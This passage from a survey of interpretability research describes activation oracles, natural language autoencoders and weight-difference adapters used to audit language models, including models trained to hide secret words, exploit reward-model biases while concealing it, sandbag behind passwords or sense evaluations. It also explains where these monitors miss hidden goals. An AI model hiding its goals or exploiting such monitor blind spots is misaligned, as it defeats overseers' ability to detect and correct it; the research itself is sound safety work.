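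In another task, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before Qwen wrote it. It kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, even for 1 + 1. About half of its answers to questions about Qwen's reasoning were generic, such as that Qwen was uncertain about its calculations. The specific ones were often wrong. On a problem about arranging plates, the oracle reported that Qwen was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". As with the Emirates Stadium, it got the general type of content right but invented the details, as one would expect from a partial reconstruction of the text.

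One result suggests that oracles can use information in activations that isn't in the text. When researchers shifted Qwen's activations very slightly towards the concept of pirates, the oracle detected the shift before it was visible in Qwen's writing, but a language model that read the same text did not. Fine-tuning on a narrow task may add a similar steady signal to a model's activations, which could explain why oracles do better on model organisms than on ordinary reasoning.

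### Better data, layers and positions

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training to address these problems. They measured progress on AObench, a new set of tests with scores adjusted so that 0 represents chance. Their full recipe raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435. They also tried several changes separately:

- New question-and-answer data raised the score by 0.066, the largest gain from any one step.
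- Taking activations from layer 22 instead of layer 18 added 0.025, and supplying layers 21 to 25 together gave a gain of about 0.05.
- For the nearby-text task, replacing web pages with the subject's own reasoning added 0.03.

Doubling the strength of the inserted activations had little effect on the overall score but raised the score for avoiding confabulation from 79% to 85%. The whole recipe raised that score from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues describe the improvements as marginal in capability but substantial in ease of use, and report that the oracles still confabulate frequently.

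The original oracle also did better with activations from more token positions. When it had to explain why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It needed about 20 positions to match a language model that read the text. Later methods supply activations from more of the network. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) inserts activations from every layer of the subject into the corresponding layers of the oracle.

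To discourage the oracle from reconstructing text, Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a subject's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The oracle received activations only from the first part. Claude had to choose questions that were hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from its activations, for example because the subject was already planning its next step.

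AObench also tests whether an oracle's answers change when it is given identical tokens from different contexts. The new oracles improved substantially on this test. If the answers change, the oracle is using more than those tokens. But attention carries information from earlier text into later activations, so the oracle could still be reconstructing that earlier text.

A stricter comparison would use a model with the same training that receives the full text instead of activations. Bauer and colleagues ran this comparison once, early in the project, and found similar performance, but they were too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. They point out that even if the text-based model did equally well on every task, oracles could still show what a particular activation contains or help to audit a different model, though they would be no better than text for monitoring.

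Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly can reveal some of its guesses. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were correct. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of cases remained. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence on the same kind of task. Agreement among 20 answers worked best for free-text replies, and scoring each candidate directly worked best when the possible answers were known in advance. Neither measure alone is enough, because an oracle that answers 10 to every arithmetic problem also produces perfect agreement.

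### Concepts an oracle learns to leave out

Training an oracle on the fine-tuned model it will examine can make the oracle worse. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained oracles on activations from either the original Qwen or one of these copies.

The clearest results came from copies that gave hints and were trained only on the word game. An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different hidden word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same word only 35%. Every oracle did worse on copies that refused to discuss their word, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

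The original oracle's success shows that the subject's activations contained the word. To test whether the failing oracles had lost this information, Bersia and Gaintseva trained a simple classifier on those oracles' own activations near the final layer. It identified the hidden word far more often than the 20% expected by chance. This is not conclusive, because the classifier might be detecting a particular fine-tuned copy rather than its word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this weakness in similar classifiers trained on the subjects' activations.

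Undoing the changes that training made to the oracle's layers 18 to 23 raised the probability it gave to the hidden word, which suggests that those changes were suppressing the word. The researchers also fine-tuned a subject to hide both "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on a leaf copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while oracles trained on a moon copy did the reverse. Both words were present in the same subject, so the blind spot came from the oracle's training.

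Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues independently found the same effect in other models, including one with a preference for Italian food and one with a fixation on military submarines. An oracle trained on the food model often missed the food preference but could still detect the submarine fixation, and the reverse was true of an oracle trained on the submarine model. The researchers suggest that a trait present throughout the training activations never helps the oracle give a correct answer, so the oracle learns to ignore it.

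If that is right, oracles are most reliable for behaviour that a model acquired after the version from which the oracle was built. But some unwanted behaviour emerges during initial training, and there may be no earlier version without it from which to build an oracle.

### Controls for an oracle's answers

An oracle's answer is evidence about the subject model only if researchers can rule out other ways of producing it. Each of the following explanations calls for its own control:

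| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The oracle already knew or guessed the answer | Ask with no activations, and with activations from an unrelated prompt |
| The prompt was enough | Give the text to a model with the same training but no activations |
| The oracle reconstructed the text | Rebuild the text from the activations and answer from that |
| The oracle substituted its own knowledge | Use facts on which the subject and the oracle disagree |
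| The wording favoured one answer | Rephrase the question and reverse the order of the options |

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of Jakkli and colleagues' study, recommends that every evaluation include tasks on which text reconstruction cannot help and a run without activations. When Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle about topics that Chinese models censor, it did at least as well without activations as with them, because it was built from Qwen and could already produce the censored facts.

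Testing whether an oracle answers from its own knowledge requires care, because the oracle usually starts as a copy of the subject model. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which the two models respond differently. If the oracle switches to the subject's response when it receives the subject's activations, it is probably using them.

Reversing the options matters most for questions with two possible answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", repeats the question with the options reversed, and averages the results. For yes-or-no questions, Bauer and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" across cases. On a test for sycophancy (deferring to the user's opinion), the original oracle's answers were only 50% accurate because it tended to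 answer "no", but its probabilities ranked a sycophantic case above an ordinary one 83% of the time. Jakkli and colleagues found only 55–60% on a similar ranking measure, so a bias towards "no" may not fully explain their poor results.

Negative answers need a separate control because an oracle can have blind spots. If an oracle's answers show no sign of a hidden goal, researchers should check that it can detect a similar goal planted in another copy of the model. An oracle can pass this check and still miss the original goal, as the leaf oracles' success with "moon" shows. Researchers should therefore also use a second oracle built from an earlier version of the subject, if an earlier version exists.

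## Turning activations into text and back: natural language autoencoders

Unlike activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do not need training questions with known answers or an auditor to think of the right question to ask. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from those words alone. A description scores higher the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. This lets researchers score a description of any activation without labelled examples, but a false description can still score well.

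### Training the two halves

An NLA consists of a verbalizer, which describes activations in text, and a reconstructor, which turns the descriptions back into activations. Both begin as copies of the subject model and need initial training, because a copy without this training writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off snippets of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

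The main training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the subject model on a text and take the activation **h** at one token and one layer, scaled to a length of 1.
2. Insert **h** into the verbalizer's prompt where a word would go, and sample several descriptions.
3. Give each description to the reconstructor, which produces an estimate **ĥ** of the activation.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between **h** and **ĥ**. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions with the smallest distances.

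This objective does not require readable text, and in early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The warm start, together with a penalty for departing from the style learned there, keeps the descriptions in English. Through the warm start, Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking may also bias the descriptions, a possibility Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study carefully.

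The method requires a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each description can be about 500 tokens long, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### What the reconstruction score measures

Researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of |**h** − **ĥ**|²) ÷ (average of |**h** − **m**|²),

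where **m** is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model has only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.28, 0.96) for the second, each squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is then 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.5 = 0.84.

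FVE was typically 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6–0.8 by the end of training. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised it by roughly the same amount.

An FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in the descriptions are true. Repeating the text can produce a fairly high FVE, as *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found with the small model Qwen3-8B. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens that Qwen had read, with no description, reached 0.64. An NLA whose verbalizer received the activations from 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8, and its descriptions reproduced an average of 11 tokens in a row from the text, compared with about three for an ordinary NLA. So 0.64 may be a fairer baseline than 0 for judging how much a description adds beyond the most recent words.

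### How a false description can score well

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* that no reconstruction score can establish that an NLA uses words with the same meanings a reader gives them. For example, if a verbalizer swapped "Spanish" and "Russian" and its reconstructor learned to swap them back, every reconstruction would be as good as before, but statements about either language would mislead a reader.

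Tests show little sign that the descriptions are written wholly in a private code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï gave the descriptions to a reconstructor from a different family of NLAs. It did as well as the original for Qwen2.5-7B but worse on some tests for Gemma 3 12B, so Gemma's NLA may have some private conventions.

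Near misses are a more common problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about a performer called Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gives the real name as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but they convey that the text is revealing someone's real name, and even something about its spelling. Training can reward such details if they bring the reconstruction closer to the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests individual claims by reversing them and measuring how much the reconstruction worsens. It finds that a reconstruction can depend on the wording of a false claim.

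An NLA can reconstruct activations even when few of its claims are plausible. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which an NLA started out writing implausible claims. After training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard NLA, though it made about a tenth as many plausible claims.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise an objection that applies even if everything a reader can check is true. They imagine a description saying that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words identifies the activation, and the claim about bad news explains its role. The reconstructor may need only the list. If someone replaced the explanation with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, any change in the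 score would depend on how much the new wording changed the reconstruction, not on whether either claim was true.

Researchers can test an explanation of an activation's role by changing the activation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported each of their case studies with evidence from outside the NLA. The objection therefore matters most where no such evidence is available, as is likely with hidden goals in a real product.

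### Tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions with known answers in five kinds of test, using Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In one, the model reads roughly 30 multiple-choice questions in which a mark appears either always beside the right answer or always beside a wrong one. A grader then uses the description to work out which.

Scores improved during training on all the tests, though some gains were small. Opus 4.6's text classification score rose from 83% to 86%, so the warm start had already produced most of that ability. Opus had a lower FVE than the two smaller models throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tests. The models differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the result suggests that FVE is a poor way to rank NLAs for different models.

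Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given only the text would probably do well on all five tests. So although the results show that the descriptions contain correct information, an input-only control like the one used for activation oracles might do equally well.

Bazzani and Mossing designed a harder test using facts that Qwen3-8B has trouble reporting from a text, such as the writer's native language or the period in which a book was written. They asked Qwen for these facts in 32 different wordings, giving it either the text or NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen using only the text, so the text did contain the information. But the NLA descriptions gave Qwen access to information that it had encoded and could not readily report.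 A stricter comparison would train a copy of Qwen to describe texts as extensively as the NLA was trained.

### Editing a description to change behaviour

If a description is right about what an activation does, editing the description should show how to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". At the line break, before Opus 4.6 had written anything, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break.

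The edit succeeded about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Other completions were odd, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently changed Haiku 3.5's at a layer where earlier research had located the plan to rhyme. The description of Opus 4.6's activation may have captured only part of the plan, or the plan may matter more at another layer.

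Adding a direction associated with "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. In a second experiment, the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and the resulting change in the activation made odd answers much more common. This effect is harder to attribute to a word association because the edit did not name any particular answer.

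Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but argue that it might represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

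### Russian replies to English prompts

The NLA was more clearly useful in explaining a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, each with a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model began to use it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

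In one conversation, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model seemed to keep returning to the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

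This is some of the best evidence in the study, because the descriptions led to a specific prediction that could easily have been wrong. Finding the faulty examples does not prove they caused the behaviour. Proving that would require training a version of the model without them. But with an activation oracle, the researchers would have had to ask whether the model thought the user was Russian, and they had not known to ask that.

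In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this explanation.

### Suspicions the model does not mention

Developers want to know whether a model behaves well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's responses, and counted a response as aware if any description indicated that the model thought it was being evaluated. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that 16% of responses were aware in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model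 never wrote that it was being tested. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations.

Nobody can observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect that belief. The measure rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the measure, though several of those differences were within the noise.

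Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing how artificial a prompt looks would respond the same way. The results support the claim that the NLA detects something related to testing, but do not establish that the model believes it is being tested.

The measure also misses cases. In a simulated blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected a suspicion. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it, so a description with no sign of suspicion is weak evidence that the model had none.

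### An audit of a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an AI agent investigate a model whose secret the researchers already knew. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about the flaws of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The documents claimed that all reward models share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, the auditing agent had to discover that Haiku knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models, not just that it had odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes.

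Without access to the training data, agents won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools, including a sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the underlying motive. The NLA sometimes described the recipe behaviour as exploiting a known bias.

NLAs also improved the results of agents with access to all the training data. They did not help agents that could search only the early training documents, because those agents found the invented documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model". NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

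The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may already have encoded the content of the invented documents. This matters because Li and colleagues' explainers output their own knowledge as if it were the subject's. However, NLAs trained at a later layer produced explanations that mentioned individual biases but not reward models. If those NLAs started from the same copy, the verbalizer's own knowledge cannot fully explain the successful audits. The difference between layers also means an auditor who picks the wrong layer could miss the motive.

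### How many claims are wrong

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare the claims in Opus 4.6's descriptions with the text Opus had been processing. A substantial share of the claims were false, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

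The researchers generated a separate description of the activation at each of the last ten tokens of each text, and claims that recurred across these descriptions were more likely to be true. A repeated claim can still be false, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer describes them all.

They also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. On average, it worsened more when they deleted a true claim than a false one, and more when they deleted a false claim related to the text than an unrelated false claim. Both patterns were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. All the tested claims were about the text, so the experiment gives no direct evidence on claims about the model's reasoning.

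Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions either contradicted the text or had no support in it. These claims were not necessarily false, since a correct guess about what comes next, or a correct statement about the model's reasoning, could count as unsupported because the text does not contain it. Even so, the descriptions were informative enough to identify the text's true continuation among ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

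When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs by the standard method, the share of unsupported claims rose by up to 11 percentage points as reconstruction improved. The rate stayed flat with the Claude models, perhaps because the two studies used different models and defined errors differently. Better reconstruction did not reduce confabulation in either study.

### Changing what training rewards

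Lek and colleagues also identified useful information that the standard training does not reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description rules out up and down. The reconstructor must still produce a single direction. If its output points right, its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the description, the average would also be 2. The verbalizer is therefore not rewarded for halving the number of possibilities.

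The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it has to remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies midway between right and up, knowing that the activation is horizontal is enough to infer that it points right. The verbalizer is rewarded for descriptions that help at many levels of noise.

The table shows the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

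| Subject model | Released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | – | 81% | 73% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions also had fewer writing defects, and accuracy in classifying the texts stayed within about one point of that of the retrained NLAs. Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification became slightly worse for two of the three models and better for Gemma. The text still did not support most claims, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not guarantee that claims are supported or that they faithfully describe the model's mechanism.

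After the usual training, Bazzani and Mossing ran 50 more rounds, using Claude Opus 4.8 to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on most other tests. But when they used a similar penalty throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola. The penalised version avoided the error by describing an academic event in a "likely university setting".

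The accuracy reward covers claims about the text and its likely continuation, but not claims about the model's inner state. Šekrst and Geld recommend treating the error rate on checkable claims as the minimum for uncheckable ones. Training against checkable errors could make this estimate too low, because it might correct names and quotations without correcting false claims about the model's reasoning.

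### Telling a true account from a close alternative

A safety monitor may have to choose between two similar accounts of what a model is doing. Denamganaï tested whether NLA descriptions are precise enough for this, using about 95 real conversations with each of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. A language model wrote a true account of each conversation and several false versions that changed one or two details, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". A judge model then ranked the accounts using either the NLA's description or the full conversation.

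Some false accounts are easy to spot from their wording alone, so Denamganaï also had the judge rank the accounts using a description from the wrong conversation. Scores show how far the real evidence moved the judge from that baseline towards a perfect ranking:

gain = (score − baseline) ÷ (perfect score − baseline).

The gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with the NLA's description, compared with 92–100% with the conversation. The descriptions helped much more in identifying which conversation an account belonged to, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen across several methods. They captured the topic but lost most of the details that separated a true account from a false one. An activation oracle did little better at separating the two, with a gain of 19%.

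A monitor that has the conversation can check these details without an NLA, so Denamganaï also tested something the conversation does not reveal. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, and the monitors had to work out whether the hint had changed the answer. Rerunning the models without the hint showed whether it had. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations of both models, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

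### When longer training hurts

Bazzani and Mossing followed several kinds of NLA through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Every auditing and diagnostic score they tracked improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing words that models had learned to hide, but not at detecting the influence of hints. Scores fell on two tests even though reconstruction continued to improve. One test was to identify when a book was written, and the other was to name a plausible method behind a mathematical answer that Qwen gave without written working.

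A likely reason is that descriptions have limited space. If naming a mathematical technique helps the reconstructor less than quoting a few words of the problem, training will favour the quotation, even though an auditor would usually prefer the technique. Developers who choose the NLA version with the highest FVE may therefore get one that is worse for their purpose.

Some of the missing information may be at other layers. On six models with secret words, the standard NLA revealed the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from layer 24, where it had trained. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers but still had the reconstructor reproduce only layer 24. This NLA was better at finding the six models' words and did about as well or better on the other tests. In a deep network, a poor description may therefore result from reading too few layers. Subtracting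 one model's activations from another's can also help. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered most of the hidden words this way in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*.

Using more layers did not help with hints. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), in which several tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Denamganaï's classifier shows that activations can contain at least some of this information, though in different models.

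### From research tool to monitor

Anthropic advises reading NLA descriptions for themes and confirming findings by other methods. It used NLAs this way when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Continuous monitoring is more demanding, because someone has to act on the descriptions before there is time to confirm them separately.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. That goal had proved difficult, and the team wanted results that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. The work is urgent partly because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a monitor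 that reads only its written reasoning may miss more.

Lindsey describes translating activations into text as a more tractable goal. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

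## Describing what fine-tuning changed in a language model

An auditor who has a fine-tuned model often has the original as well. If both process the same text, subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes most of the text's contribution, and what remains should mainly reflect the fine-tuning. Researchers who did the fine-tuning also know what a correct description should contain. Describing the difference between the two models is a deep-network counterpart of VERBA's task, but here the difference comes from training on new data instead of random noise.

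### Subtracting the original model's activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe fine-tuned models with a method they call the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It has four steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
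2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result at each of the five positions.
3. Insert each average difference into a prompt about repeating words, and list the words the model is most likely to produce next.
4. Add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts, as strongly as possible without making the answers incoherent.

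The web text is unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaging cancels most of what is specific to any one sample, so a theme in the resulting words or answers probably comes from the change in the model. For a version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the most likely words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began "Triple the risk to make returns?"

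An agent based on GPT-5 reads the words and answers and writes a description of what the fine-tuning was for. In some runs, it can first test possible descriptions by sending prompts to both models. Minder and colleagues compared this agent with others that had no ADL results and received only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts, but could send more prompts. The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word and one expressed a fondness for cats. Another language model, which was given the true purpose of the fine-tuning, graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

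| Agent | Extra prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL did much better even when it could not question the models. According to the abstract, it was over 30 times better at identifying specific details. That ratio depends on the 1% in the last row, which cannot be a share of 33 models because one model would be about 3%.

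For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the agent can get a grade of 2 by naming only the general subject. Higher grades require particular facts, such as the claim that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. One description of such a model got a 3 for "technical culinary instruction" with an emphasis on scientific terms. From that description, an auditor would learn what the training documents were about, but not that many of the facts in them were false.

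### Why narrow fine-tuning leaves such clear traces

A model trained only on documents about baking can reduce its errors on them by always favouring the subject, even at the start of an unrelated text. Minder and colleagues argue that ADL detects this constant bias. They regard the bias as a form of overfitting, because it helps on the training documents but hurts on other text.

They tested this by removing the lean. If **f** is the fine-tuned model's activation, **o** is the original's and **u** is the direction of the average difference, scaled to a length of 1, then

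new activation = **f** + [(**o** − **f**) · **u**] **u**.

This restores the original model's value along **u** and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. All three small models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. The Qwen and Llama models also became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected under the overfitting account. The result for Gemma was unclear because its activations had changed so much that restoring the original model's values in other directions also disrupted it.

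If a constant subject causes the traces, adding documents on other subjects should weaken them. The researchers mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 fine-tuning documents, and even 4,000 samples of it substantially reduced the traces. When they used equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5.

The extra data can also interfere with the fine-tuning. Llama's traces disappeared with the smallest amount of added data, but Llama also learned the false facts less well. Qwen and Gemma lost much less of what they had learned as their traces faded, so a model can keep a planted belief that ADL hardly detects. A description that contains nothing unusual is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning changed nothing important.

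Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. In another test, the researchers subtracted the activations of the base model, which had not yet had chat training, so the difference included the effects of both chat training and the false facts. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before, which suggests that the narrow training dominated the difference. ADL's high scores may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would describe a commercial model trained on varied data. The same caution applies to the many tests of activation oracles and NLAs that also used narrowly fine-tuned models.

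### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, start from the change in the weights instead of the activations. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, needs thousands of fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a label that gives its known change. The researchers then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any of these copies answer a question about its change correctly. The weights of the model that answers are

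original weights + fine-tuning change + adapter.

The order of addition makes no difference, so we can view the result either as a fine-tuned model that has learned to describe itself or as an explainer, built from the original model, that takes the fine-tuning change as its input.

In one setting, each of 4,760 copies of the model was trained to bring up a particular topic only when the prompt began with a secret code. One copy, for instance, compared language models to basketball stars if the code started with 432. The adapter learned from 4,660 copies, and the researchers tested it on the other 100 by asking what topic each had been trained on. In the other setting, each copy learned from 100 invented news stories about the same event, and the adapter had to produce the headline the stories were based on.

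A language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the truth. For the comparison methods, another model turned the fine-tuned model's replies into a guess.

| Method | Topic, Qwen3 4B | Topic, Gemma 3 4B | News, Qwen3 4B | News, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ask 20 questions | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| Ask 20 questions with the secret code | 4.73 | 4.62 | – | – |
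| Request a news story | – | – | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| Adapter | 4.76 | 4.82 | 4.22 | 4.56 |

The hidden topics are a better test than the news task. Without the code, the models' replies revealed almost nothing about the topic, while the adapter did as well as an auditor who already knew the code. The question was also the same for every copy, so the adapter could not have inferred the topic from the wording. On the news task, just asking for a story and summarising it came fairly close to the adapter's score.

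The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, scoring 4.66 when the character was at the start of the prompt and 4.58 when it was at a random position. But the training copies all had very small weight changes, and results varied when fine-tuning had altered all of a model's weights. Gemma's score fell only to 4.58, while Qwen's fell to 2.75. Asking the same Qwen models 20 questions with the code still scored 4.53, so the models had learned their topics and the adapter's output failed to identify them.

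The adapters did not work on kinds of change they were not trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 and 1.08 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 and 1.16 on the topic models, hardly better than asking the models directly. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code itself, and these failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models. They tentatively suggest that it may be easier for a model to produce a variant of a hidden behaviour than to work backwards to the input that causes it. The resulting descriptions cover what a model does but not when it does it, which may be more urgent to know if the behaviour is dangerous.

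### More varied training

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to make these adapters less narrow by using larger models and more varied examples. The models they used for training had habits such as downplaying fire risks, introducing spelling errors or answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. A second stage of training favoured accurate reports over invented ones.

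Accuracy on new behaviours of familiar kinds rose with model size, from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. The larger Qwen3 models also have more layers, so the reports improved even as depth increased. Without the adapter, the models reported their behaviours less than 10% of the time at every size.

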